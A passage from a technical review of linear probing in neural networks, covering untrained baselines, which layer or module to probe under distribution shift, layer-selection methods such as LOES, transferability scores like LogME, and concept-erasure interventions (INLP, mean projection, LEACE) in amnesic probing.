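Training raised reverse R² by a factor of seven to eleven, far more than it raised forward R², but the positions still accounted for at most 38% of the variance they could have. Kutluozen and colleagues place these networks between a random feature map and a linear world model. The transfer result is well supported for most of the networks but not for CLIP, whose untrained copy did almost as well as the trained one.

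Across the three DINOv3 models, the untrained baseline also rises with layer width, from 0.45 to 0.74. The gain from training therefore shrinks from 0.41 to 0.17, although the largest model decodes positions better than the smallest. ResNet-50, with 2,048 features, scored 0.93 when pretrained and 0.95 when untrained.

A high reverse R² does not prove learning either. The shrunken pixels reached 0.166 and 42% of their ceiling, a higher fraction than any of the six transformers. On dSprites, a collection of single shapes on a plain background, untrained DINOv3-B scored 0.61 and the pretrained version 0.09. When one object is all that varies in an image, its position and size account for much of the variation in the pixels, so a random network that stays close to its input also scores high. On photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes, training did help, with two pretrained networks reaching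 28–36% of the ceiling, compared with 7–11% when untrained.

Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that a factor encoded faithfully along a curve also fails their tests. For instance, a layer whose only two features are the cosine and sine of an angle encodes the angle perfectly, but a linear function of the angle, measured from 0 to 360 degrees, explains only 30% of the features' variance. A linear function of the angle's cosine and sine explains 100%. In two of six comparisons on simple image collections, the choice of coding determined whether the pretrained or the untrained network scored higher.

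The definition of a linear world model is also much stricter than what most people mean by saying a network has learned a feature. A general-purpose image network has to represent textures, lighting and thousands of kinds of object, so any 12 numbers should account for only a small part of its variance. The next layer can still read them by using larger weights. The network may therefore have learned the probed factors even when a low reverse R² gives good reason to doubt that it is organised around them.

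### What a score above the untrained baseline establishes

If a probe does clearly better on a trained network than on several untrained copies, with λ chosen separately for each network, training made the label easier for a linear predictor to extract at that sample size. The architecture, layer width and probe therefore cannot fully explain the trained network's score.

A higher probe score after training does not by itself show that the network learned the property. On GPT-2, training raised a logistic probe's accuracy on the control task by 13 points, even though the model could not have learned the control tags, which Li and colleagues assigned at random. Training had made words easier to identify, which helps a probe predict any label that depends on the word. The gain on real parts of speech was 51 points, so about 38 points remain after subtracting the gain on random tags. Comparing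 trained and untrained networks on both real and control labels gives better evidence than either check alone.

Training may have improved the features even if the trained network's score only matches the baseline, because both scores may be close to the maximum, as with ELMo's 96.6% and the random network's 96.3%. Zhang and Bowman, cited by Hewitt and Liang, found almost no difference between trained and untrained networks on parts of speech when the probe had plenty of training data, but a significant difference when it had less. The learning curve from the protocol for comparing layers is therefore worth running on the untrained network too. If the trained network reaches the same accuracy with a tenth of the labels, training has made its features more discriminative, which the final score doesn't show.

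## Whether a higher score marks a better layer or model

Researchers usually want to know which layer to take features from or which of several pretrained networks to use, not only whether training made a label easier to decode. A probe score is a good guide to this choice only if it ranks the candidates in the same order as their accuracy on the intended task, which often involves new kinds of input or further training of the network.

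### Why some curves peak before the last layer

A supervised classifier is trained so that a linear layer can read the classes from its last hidden layer, so a probe for the same classes should do best there, as it did in ResNet-50. But most networks that researchers probe today were trained on a different task from the one the probe tests. The last layers of a language model, for example, compute a prediction of the next token, and that task doesn't require them to keep the topic or mood of a text in a form that a linear probe can read.

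Late layers can also make a property harder to decode without erasing it. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs, and one direction in its features tracks coat colour. Colour doesn't help predict the training labels, so later layers can shrink that direction. If the direction's variance is 1 at layer 8 and 0.01 at layer 12, a ridge probe with a penalty of 0.05 per example keeps 95% of the colour weight at layer 8 but only 17% at layer 12. Layer 8 will look much better for decoding colour unless the researcher has enough labels to lower the penalty.

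In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) measured how common early peaks are in language models. They tested the output of every layer of several models, including Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba and BERT, on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. The tasks included clustering and reranking as well as classification, so these are not all probe scores.

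To explain the peaks, Skean and colleagues measured how evenly each layer spreads its features over different directions. Let $Z$ hold one feature vector per token, and let $p_i$ be the $i$-th eigenvalue of $ZZ^\top$ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. Their main measure is the entropy

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Two equally strong directions give an entropy of 0.69, while a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. In Pythia, which predicts each token from the ones before it, the entropy dips sharply in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues suggest that these layers have filtered out noise but still hold the information required for the tasks. In BERT, which processes the whole sentence at once, the entropy stays high throughout.

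They then probed five image networks on ImageNet. In four of them, accuracy rose through the last layer. The fifth, AIM, learns by predicting the next patch of an image and did best at an intermediate layer. They concluded that the main reason intermediate layers do best is autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each piece from the previous ones. This is doubtful as a full explanation, because they report that intermediate layers also do best in BERT, a language model that is not autoregressive.

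### Distribution shift

The image test had another limitation, which was that the networks' pretraining data had already included ImageNet. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) therefore probed a vision transformer on 11 other image collections. The transformer has 86 million parameters and was trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They fitted logistic probes to every layer of the frozen network. They then fine-tuned a copy on each collection, training all its weights further on the new labels, and probed that copy too.

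In the fine-tuned copies, accuracy was highest at the end of the network. In the frozen network, the late layers did worse on datasets that seemed further from the pretraining data, such as photographs with heavy speckle noise. Odonnat and colleagues concluded that distribution shift, a difference between the pretraining data and the new data, causes the decline.

The experiment is good evidence against the idea that only autoregressive networks peak early, but it doesn't isolate the effect of shift. Fine-tuning exposes the network to the new images and also trains it on the labels that the probe predicts, and either could move the peak to the end of the network. The team also didn't measure shift directly. They ordered the collections by accuracy after fine-tuning, which depends on both the task's difficulty and how unfamiliar its images are.

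Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, took networks trained on one version of a dataset and tested probes on a shifted version with the same classes. In CMNIST, for example, the digits are coloured, and the link between colour and digit changes between training and testing. They fitted the probes to a large set of shifted examples and compared the best intermediate layer with the last hidden layer. The table gives the intermediate layer's lead in percentage points.

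| Shifted data | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | +16.8 | +1.1 |
| CIFAR-10C (corrupted photographs, 10 classes) | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| CIFAR-100C (corrupted photographs, 100 classes) | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| MultiCelebA (faces, accuracy on the worst group) | +6.3 | – |

The lead was often larger with fewer labels. On MultiCelebA, it grew to 27.0 points when the probes had at most 3% of the shifted examples. This suggests that the last hidden layer still contains much of the information, but along directions that take many labels to find.

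Uselis and Oh also fitted probes to unshifted data and tested them on shifted data. Intermediate layers then led by 7 points on CMNIST and by 20 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They call this setting zero-shot, but they chose the layer using labelled examples from the shifted data. Someone without such examples would not know which layer to pick, and the last layer could score best on unshifted validation data.

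*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, by Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), is the largest study of the question so far. They fitted nearly 90,000 logistic probes to 15 image networks on 18 datasets. For each pair of network and dataset, they recorded how much better a probe did at the best location in the network than at the output of the last layer. The average gain on a dataset rose with its difficulty (rank correlation 0.87), which they defined as the average error of last-layer probes.

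Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a probe that already gets 99% right can gain at most one point. For the 307-million-parameter DINOv2, the best location added 1.0 point on satellite images and 5.4 points on RxRx1, a very difficult set of microscope images. But it removed 38% of the errors on the satellite images and only 6% on RxRx1, so the gain doesn't simply grow with difficulty when measured as the share of errors removed.

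Their test with corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs is more convincing. They fitted the probes to clean images and scored them on corrupted ones. The best layer moved earlier as the corruption got worse, which a lack of room for improvement cannot explain. The study also weakens the case for autoregression as the main cause. At 307 million parameters, the autoregressive family, AIMv2, gained 1.8 points on average, less than DINOv2 (2.4) or an ordinary supervised transformer (4.4).

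### Which part of a layer to probe

A transformer layer performs several operations, and a probe can read the features after any of them. The layer first mixes information between positions by attention and adds the result to its input. It then normalises the sum, expands it to about four times as many features, applies a nonlinear activation function, compresses the result to the original width, and adds it back. Most researchers probe only the final output. The next table gives probe accuracies for operations in the 86-million-parameter transformer, each at its best layer, with the number of features in brackets.

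| Images | Normalised (768) | Expanded (3,072) | After activation (3,072) | Layer output (768) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 33.07% | 31.11% | 34.90% | 32.99% |
| Motion blur | 67.75% | 66.80% | 71.15% | 67.75% |
| Speckle noise | 59.95% | 59.90% | 63.35% | 59.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.20% | 92.28% | 85.30% | 92.07% |
| Flowers | 96.62% | 96.44% | 91.64% | 96.62% |

The activations did best on the sketches and corrupted photographs and worst on the two easy collections. Width could still be the reason, even though the expanded features are just as wide and had no such advantage. The expanded features are a linear function of the normalised ones, so they span at most 768 dimensions and a linear predictor can get nothing extra from them. Only the activation function adds new dimensions. A random layer of the same width would also add dimensions, so an untrained baseline is needed before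 crediting the gain to learning.

The expanded features also scored about two points lower than the normalised features on sketches. The best possible linear predictor does equally well on both sets of features unless the expansion loses a direction, in which case it may do worse on the expanded ones. Differences of this size can therefore come entirely from how a probe with limited data handles a change of coordinates.

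In the larger study, the activations were the best choice for 64.8% of the 270 pairs of image network and dataset, and the layer output for only 5.9%. Odonnat and colleagues recommend probing the activations in the last layer, which beat the usual choice in 63.7% of pairs. The earlier study, however, found that accuracy from the activations fell sharply in the last layers under strong shift. The two studies used different networks. They also reduced each image to one vector in different ways, the earlier one with a special summary token and the later one by averaging over image patches, so advice about the best location may not carry over from one procedure to the other.

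One study fitted over 54,000 probes to nine language models on 24 classification tasks. The best location for a probe was usually the normalised features between 50% and 70% of the way through the model.

| Model | Last layer output | Output at 60% depth | Normalised features at 60% depth | Best location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6% | 55.5% | 58.6% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9% | 61.3% | 62.3% | 62.8% |
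| Qwen3 8B | 57.6% | 58.3% | 61.1% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | 62.6% | 64.2% | 64.3% |

The normalised features have the same width as the layer output, so width can't explain these gains, but scale might explain some of them. Normalisation gives each token's vector a similar length, so a few very long vectors can't dominate the average over a text, and a given penalty strength has roughly the same effect at every layer. Moving to 60% depth without changing the type of feature helped less, and hurt the smallest Llama model.

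The accuracies in the "best location" columns are upper limits, because Odonnat and colleagues picked the best location by test accuracy. They also chose their two recommended locations after seeing the results on these datasets, so the average gain of 2.4 points for language models may be somewhat smaller on new tasks.

### LOES: choosing several layers with ridge probes

Batra and colleagues use ridge probes to choose a set of layers whose features complement each other. Their method, Layer-wise Optimal Embedding Selection (LOES), works on a sample of labelled examples with one-hot targets $Y$:

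1. Fit a ridge probe to each layer. Pick the layer with the lowest sum of squared-error loss and a penalty for uneven variance across directions.
2. For every other layer, remove the part of its features that the chosen layers can predict. If $X_S$ holds the features of the chosen layers side by side, what remains of layer $\ell$ is
$$\tilde X_\ell = X_\ell - X_S(X_S^\top X_S + \varepsilon I)^{-1}X_S^\top X_\ell,$$
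where ε is a small number that keeps the inverse stable.
3. Fit a ridge probe from $\tilde X_\ell$ to the residual $R = Y - \hat Y$, where $\hat Y$ is the running prediction from the chosen layers.
4. Give each candidate the score
$$\text{Loss}_\ell + \alpha(1-\text{Iso}_\ell) + \gamma\,\text{Red}_\ell - \eta\,\text{Tri}_\ell$$
and choose the layer with the lowest.
5. Fit a new ridge probe from the chosen layer's original features to $Y$, add its predictions to $\hat Y$, and return to step 2 until there are enough layers, usually three or four.

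The three geometric terms are Iso, Red and Tri. Iso (isotropy) is the mean of the eigenvalues of the layer's covariance matrix divided by their standard deviation, so it is high when the features vary about equally in all directions. Red (redundancy) measures how strongly the layer's features align with those of a layer already chosen. Tri is the average area of triangles whose corners are three class means, so it is high when the classes do not lie along a line. After LOES chooses the layers, a small trained network compresses and combines their features to predict the label.

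Step 5 can make the residual larger even when the added layer predicts the target well. Suppose the target is 1 and the first layer predicts 0.9, leaving a residual of 0.1. If the second layer on its own also predicts 0.9, the running prediction becomes 1.8 and the residual −0.8. LOES then scores the third layer by how well it predicts −0.8, although the first two layers had already explained nearly all of the target. Fitting the new probe to the residual would avoid this. Step 2 still removes repeated features, which may be why the method works anyway.

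With three layers, LOES beat the last layer in 39 of 42 combinations of image network and dataset. The gains were large for classifying car models and small for Mini-ImageNet, whose classes come from ImageNet. With DINOv2-S, for instance, accuracy rose from 48.6% to 60.9% on cars and from 93.7% to 94.3% on Mini-ImageNet. This fits the pattern that late layers work best on familiar classes.

Three layers also give the classifier more features than one. In a separate comparison on cars, the last layer of a frozen DINOv2-S reached 49.4%, the last three layers together 50.1%, and the three layers chosen by LOES 60.1%. The extra features alone therefore explain little of the gain in that case. They matter more in ModernBERT, a language model with 22 layers:

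| Layers of ModernBERT | Scenario task | MTOP task | Selection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 62.8% | 78.1% | – |
| Four random layers | 77.5% | 93.9% | – |
| Four best layers by trained probe, 1 epoch each | 76.8% | 91.1% | 168 s |
| Four best layers by trained probe, 5 epochs each | 78.8% | 94.6% | 840 s |
| Four layers chosen by LOES | 78.5% | 94.5% | 5.2 s |

Both tasks involve classifying short requests by subject. LOES matched the slower method in a fraction of the time, mostly because it uses the closed-form solution, so any selection method based on ridge probes could be similarly fast. But four randomly chosen layers scored within about one point of LOES on both tasks. On these tasks, nearly all of the improvement comes from using layers at different depths rather than from choosing them carefully.

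Batra and colleagues trained classifiers on all 220 sets of three layers in BERT-base to see how close LOES comes to the best choice. On MTOP, the last layer reached 95.5%, the set LOES chose 96.7% and the best set 97.8%. On an emotion task, the figures were 68.4%, 69.4% and 71.1%. LOES thus achieved about half of the possible gain over the last layer on MTOP and a little over a third on the emotion task.

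Results were mixed for choosing a single layer, which is closer to the usual purpose of a probe. On MTOP, LOES picked layer 3 of ModernBERT, which reached 92.5%, compared with 81.4% for the last layer. In BERT-base, it picked layer 7, which reached 96.1%, below the last layer's 96.7%.

The ablations show how much the ridge term contributes by itself. Each version in the next table selects four layers of ModernBERT for MTOP.

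| Terms used | Labelled examples for selection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge loss only | 64 | 90.6% |
| Ridge loss only | 512 | 90.9% |
| Ridge loss and redundancy | 512 | 93.0% |
| Ridge loss and isotropy | 64 | 95.9% |
| All terms | 512 | 96.0% |

Isotropy, which ignores the labels, adds about five points. This is only weak evidence that ridge probes are poor at ranking layers. ModernBERT-base has 768 features per layer, more than the number of examples in any of these runs, and Batra and colleagues fixed λ at 0.001. With a penalty this weak, a probe can fit almost any labels on 64 or 512 examples, so the training loss is probably near zero at every layer and of little use for ranking them. Leave-one-out error would test the ridge term more fairly, and the shortcut formula gives it with almost no extra computation.

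They also varied λ from 0.00001 to 0.01, and accuracy changed by less than 1.4 points. All of these values are small, so the result doesn't show that a fixed λ is safe in general. The main experiments used 20% of the training data for selection, which makes the ridge loss more informative on large datasets.

Selecting layers by ridge loss alone worked better on a speech task, recognising fake recordings. The four layers of Wav2Vec 2.0 chosen this way reached 95.5%, compared with 94.8% for the last four layers and 98.3% for the full method. The ridge loss favoured late layers, while the full method chose the first four.

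### Linear probing against fine-tuning

Using probes to compare whole models is also a problem because many users will fine-tune the model they choose, which changes its features. A probe on the frozen network measures only the features before fine-tuning.

Early evidence supported using probe scores to compare models. *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLRv2, a family of image networks that learn without labels by matching altered copies of the same picture. Networks with higher linear probe scores generally also did better after fine-tuning on a small share of the ImageNet labels.

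In masked autoencoders, a large gain in linear probe accuracy can come with almost no gain in accuracy after fine-tuning. These networks train an encoder to process the visible patches of an image and a decoder to reconstruct the hidden ones, and users keep only the encoder after training. He, Chen and colleagues (2021) varied the depth of the decoder in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*. Going from one block to eight raised the encoder's linear probe accuracy from 65.5% to 73.5%, but its fine-tuned accuracy only from 84.8% to 84.9%. With a shallow decoder, the encoder's last layers have to do part of the reconstruction, which makes their features less suitable for a linear probe, but fine-tuning can repurpose those layers.

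Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, compared evaluation methods across 26 networks, each a ResNet-50 or a ViT-B/16 vision transformer trained on ImageNet without labels. They scored every network on ImageNet with a linear probe, with a nearest-neighbour classifier, and by fine-tuning on 100%, 10% or 1% of the labels. They then checked how well each method's ranking of the networks predicted their ranking on eleven other datasets.

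Linear probing on ImageNet was the best predictor on average, with a rank correlation of 0.85, just ahead of nearest neighbours at 0.84. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.85 means the ranking puts about 83% of pairs of models in the right order. The mistakes will mostly involve models with similar scores, which are often the ones a user is choosing between.

ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning on 10% of the labels was the best predictor of accuracy after fine-tuning on a new dataset. Accuracy after full fine-tuning on ImageNet was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 for datasets with new categories and 0.61 for familiar categories in new styles, such as drawings. Linear probe accuracy was also a better predictor than accuracy after full fine-tuning, so a probe can be useful even to someone who plans to fine-tune. Marks and colleagues suggest that the number of training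 steps matters, because the new datasets were smaller than ImageNet and fine-tuning on them resembled a short run on ImageNet more than a full one.

Networks trained by reconstruction gained more from fine-tuning, relative to their probe scores, than networks trained to tell images apart. Marks and colleagues attribute this difference to architecture, because the reconstruction networks were vision transformers, and vision transformers in general gained relatively more. Two methods, DINO and MoCo v3, each had a transformer and a ResNet version, and in both cases the transformer gained relatively more. Marks and colleagues therefore also questioned the common view that networks trained by reconstruction have powerful features that a linear probe can't read.

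Two methods are limited evidence, and the decoder experiment suggests the opposite. He et al. changed the probe score by eight points while keeping the same encoder architecture, with almost no effect on fine-tuning. Architecture may explain the average difference between the families, but the pretraining task can also affect the probe score.

Normalising the features before probing also affects the comparison. It made no difference for some networks but greatly improved the scores of others, especially those trained on masked images. A researcher who skips this step could conclude that masked training produces poor features when the main problem is their scale.

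Batra and colleagues' more recent results for LOES compare frozen and fine-tuned networks, but only for layers of one model, DINOv2-S. They tested three selected layers against the last layer on seven image datasets. On all seven, the selected layers' lead was smaller after fine-tuning, falling from 10.7 points to 5.1 on cars and from 7.0 to 2.1 on textures. Differences between frozen features can therefore be larger than what a user will gain after fine-tuning, even when the order stays the same.

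### LogME and other closed-form scores

Fine-tuning every candidate model takes a lot of compute, so researchers have developed transferability scores meant to predict the result from frozen features. One of these, LogME (You, Liu and colleagues, 2021), is closely related to the ridge probe. It computes how probable the observed labels are, averaged over all the weights the probe might have had.

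The model assumes that each weight comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance $1/a$, and that each label equals the linear score plus noise of variance $1/\beta$. For one column of targets $y$, averaging over the weights gives an exact formula, called the log evidence:

$$\ln p(y \mid X) = \frac n2\ln\frac{\beta}{2\pi} + \frac d2\ln a - \frac\beta2\|y-Xm\|^2 - \frac a2\|m\|^2 - \frac12\ln\big|aI+\beta X^\top X\big|.$$

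Here $m$ is the ridge solution with penalty $\lambda = a/\beta$. The formula rewards a close fit and penalises large weights. The terms with $\ln a$ and the determinant also penalise flexibility, because a model that can fit many different sets of labels assigns less probability to the observed labels.

LogME chooses $a$ and β to maximise the evidence, alternating between the ridge solution and the updates

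$$a = \frac{\mathrm{df}(\lambda)}{\|m\|^2}, \qquad \beta = \frac{n - \mathrm{df}(\lambda)}{\|y-Xm\|^2},$$

where $\mathrm{df}(\lambda)$ is the effective degrees of freedom. It then divides the evidence by $n$ and, for classification, averages over the one-hot columns. Each set of features thus gets its own penalty strength without a validation set. The method isn't fully closed-form, but a single decomposition of the features covers every update.

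With many more examples than features and labels of unit variance, the result approaches

$$-\tfrac12\ln\big(2\pi e\,(1-R^2)\big).$$

LogME is −1.42 for features with an R² of 0, as in the XOR problem, and −0.61 for features with an R² of 0.8. With enough data and a single column of targets, it therefore ranks layers in the same order as the best linear R². It differs from an ordinary ridge score mainly when labels are scarce.

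LogME also has the ridge probe's weakness when there are several classes. In the example of three classes in a row, the middle class has an R² of 0, so LogME gives its column the same evidence as it would if the features were useless.

An older measure, the H-score, is even closer to quantities derived earlier. Bao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Transferability in Task Transfer Learning*, defined it as

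$$\mathrm{Tr}\big((S_w+S_b)^{-1}S_b\big).$$

For two classes, this score equals the training R² of a ridge probe with no penalty. As the number of features approaches the number of examples, the score becomes high for any labels, and when there are more features than examples, the inverse doesn't exist.

Researchers judge such scores by how well they predict the ranking of models after fine-tuning, but that test is unstable. Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022), in *How Stable Are Transferability Metrics Evaluations?*, compared scores across 715,000 variations of the experimental set-up, including changes to the candidate models and the target dataset. Even small changes could reverse which of two scores looked better. When they averaged over many experiments, LogME was best at choosing a source dataset for image segmentation, but other scores were best for other purposes. If one score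 does better than another on a few models and datasets, that is therefore weak evidence that it will do better elsewhere.

### When to trust the ranking

A ranking is most reliable when the researcher fits and scores the probes on the kind of inputs and labels the features will be used with. ImageNet scores can substitute for scores on that data to some extent. Marks and colleagues found that linear probing on ImageNet had a correlation of 0.95 with the nearest-neighbour ranking on datasets with new categories, but predicted the ranking less reliably on datasets with new styles. If the inputs will change after deployment, the validation set needs labelled examples of the changed inputs, because the layer that does best on clean data may not do best on corrupted data.

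Ranking layers or models by probe score is most informative when the network will stay frozen and a linear predictor will use its features, because the probe is then a small version of the final system. If the model will be fine-tuned, probe scores can shorten the list of candidates, but a short fine-tuning run on a fraction of the labels is a better way to choose among those that remain.

A wider layer or model can get a higher probe score even when everything else is equal. A ResNet-50 gives a probe 2,048 averaged features and a ViT-B/16 only 768, which may partly explain why ResNets have higher probe scores relative to their accuracy after fine-tuning. The effect of width is easier to check between layers. Uselis and Oh repeated their comparison of layers with a control for the number of features and reached similar conclusions, so width does not seem to explain the advantage of intermediate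 layers under distribution shift.

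## Whether the network uses what the probe decodes

A probe score can help a researcher choose a layer even if the network does not use the information that the probe decodes. Suppose a layer outputs two features and the next layer multiplies the second by zero. A probe on the second feature may predict a label perfectly, yet changing that feature would not change the network's output. To show that a network uses some information, a researcher has to intervene on the features and measure the effect on the output.

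### Properties that the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on tasks where a grammatical property could not help, then probed for that property. The networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From about 393,000 sentence pairs, the researchers kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help with these pairs because it never varied. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. They repeated this with pairs whose subjects were all singular, and with pairs whose objects were all singular.

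The probe was a small neural network, tested on sentences in which the property did vary. The table gives its accuracy on a recurrent network that averages its hidden states over the sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Word vectors | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | Pretrained | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject number | Pretrained | 79.5% | 78.8% |
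| Object number | Pretrained | 76.1% | 75.5% |
| Tense | Learned from scratch | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | Learned from scratch | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | Learned from scratch | 63.9% | 63.8% |

The scores hardly depended on whether the property could help with the task. Much of the decodable information came from the pretrained word vectors. Random layers can also make properties decodable, so even the scores in the last three rows may not reflect anything the networks learned about grammar.

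The automatic tense labels used to select the pairs matched the probing labels for only about 89% of sentences, so some present-tense sentences probably remained. In a synthetic test that avoids this problem, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to decide whether two strings start with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, although smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information.

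Decodability and use can also be correlated. Belinkov cites a 2021 study in which models' predictions tended to be more consistent with a property when it was easier to extract, as measured by description length. A high probe score doesn't establish whether the network uses the property, so determining that requires an intervention.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove a property from a layer and measure how much worse the network does. They tested BERT on predicting words, using a removal method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

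1. Fit a linear SVM that predicts the property from the layer's features.
2. Project out the direction that the SVM uses. For a direction $w$ of length 1, this replaces $h$ with $h - (w\cdot h)\,w$. With several classes, do this for the direction of each class.
3. Fit a new SVM to the edited features, and repeat until its accuracy is within one point of always guessing the commonest class.
4. Pass the edited features through the rest of the network and measure its accuracy.
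5. Start again from the original features, remove the same number of random directions, and compare.

The last step is necessary because any large edit does some damage. The next table shows the results for BERT's last layer. The input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
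|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that a probe can decode but the rest of the network does not seem to need. Parts of speech, however, do seem to matter. When BERT had to guess hidden words, removing information about the 12 part-of-speech classes cut its accuracy from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Random damage would be unlikely to affect determiners so much more than nouns, and random removal did not reduce accuracy on determiners.

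Elazar and colleagues conclude from a rank correlation of 0.085 that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance. This is weak evidence, because with only six properties a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The drops in performance also depend on how many directions the method removes. BERT's layers have 768 features, so removing up to 738 directions leaves very little information of any kind, and removing random directions did almost as much damage as removing grammatical relations.

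### The predictive direction and the encoding direction

INLP needs so many directions partly because the direction that best predicts a concept is usually not the one along which the network encodes it. Two features are enough to show this. Let $y$ be a concept with the values 1 and −1, let $f$ be an unrelated property with the values 2 and −2, and suppose that the network adds them together as

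$$h = y\,(1,0) + f\,(1,1) = (y+f,\; f).$$

All four combinations are equally likely:

| $y$ | $f$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1-h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The encoding direction of $y$ is (1, 0), since changing $y$ while $f$ stays fixed moves the features along it. But the least-squares probe reproduces $y$ exactly with weights (1, −1). The second feature alone contains no information about $y$. The probe gives it a negative weight because subtracting it cancels the interference from $f$ in the first feature. Someone who took the weights as a description of the code would wrongly conclude that the network stores part of $y$ in the second feature.

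The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference points along the encoding direction. But that direction predicts the class poorly, because f is larger than y and the sign of $h_1$ is therefore right for only two of the four points. A ridge probe moves from the predictive direction towards the difference of means as λ grows.

The choice matters when a researcher wants to edit the features instead of reading them. Adding (2, 0) to the third point turns it into the first point, which switches the concept without changing $f$. Adding the probe's direction (1, −1) instead also raises the probe's score from −1 to 1, but it lowers the second feature from 2 to 1, which changes $f$.

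The difference of means is reliable here only because $f$ is unrelated to $y$. If $f$ equals $2y$ in three quarters of the examples, the class means become (2, 1) and (−2, −1), and their difference tilts towards the direction of $f$. The least-squares weights stay at (1, −1) because $h_1 - h_2$ still equals $y$. If the features were noisy, the probe's weights would shift too, since $f$ would provide extra evidence about $y$. Neither method reliably recovers the encoding direction when concepts are correlated.

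### Equalising the class means

In the uncorrelated example, one INLP step projects out (1, −1) and leaves both features equal to their average. The class means still differ, by (1, 1), so a least-squares probe on the edited features has an R² of 0.06. Removing this difference requires a second projection, which sets both features to zero and destroys $f$ along with $y$.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, on any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same mean. In a ridge probe, equal class means make $X^\top Y$ zero, so all the weights are zero. Mean projection applies the same idea by projecting out the differences between class means, without fitting a predictor.

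The LEACE method (least-squares concept erasure) finds the linear edit that equalises the means with the smallest average squared change to the features. For two classes, its closed-form solution reduces to

$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot(h-\bar h)}{w\cdot\Delta}\,\Delta, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta,$$

where Δ is the difference of the class means and Σ the covariance matrix of the features. LEACE therefore uses both directions. It measures the concept along $w$, the direction of the least-squares probe, and subtracts it along the difference of means.

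| Removal in the example | Edited features | Difference of class means | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one step | both equal to $(h_1+h_2)/2$ | (1, 1) | 0.5 |
| INLP, two steps | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 9 |
| Mean projection | (0, $f$) | (0, 0) | 5 |
| LEACE | ($f$, $f$) | (0, 0) | 1 |

LEACE leaves $f\,(1,1)$, which is exactly what the network would have produced without the concept. If $f$ and $y$ were correlated, any method that equalises the means would also have to remove part of $f$.

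The guarantee covers convex losses, which do not include accuracy. In the XOR problem the class means are equal, yet a straight line can classify three of the four points correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear predictor may also do better than chance on ranking-based scores after erasure.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiment for three of the six properties. Each table cell gives word accuracy after removing the property, then after removing the same number of random directions.

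| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

INLP removed 779, 765 and 240 directions for the three properties, while the other methods removed 41, 45 and 12. With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the properties, so these results are not evidence that BERT uses those two. With mean projection and LEACE, targeted removal did more damage in every case, and random removal did almost no damage.

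The re-run therefore supports the original conclusion that BERT relies on grammatical information, but the estimated effect is much smaller. Removing grammatical relations with LEACE lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points, compared with 87 in the original experiment. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the true labels back to the edited model and retrained its final stage. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE but only to 87% after INLP, which suggests that INLP had removed a lot of other information.

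The test was not repeated for phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable. Still, INLP tends to remove too much, and using it to remove phrase boundaries did not harm BERT's word predictions. This is fairly good evidence that the predictions don't need phrase boundaries at the last layer.

### When removal changes nothing

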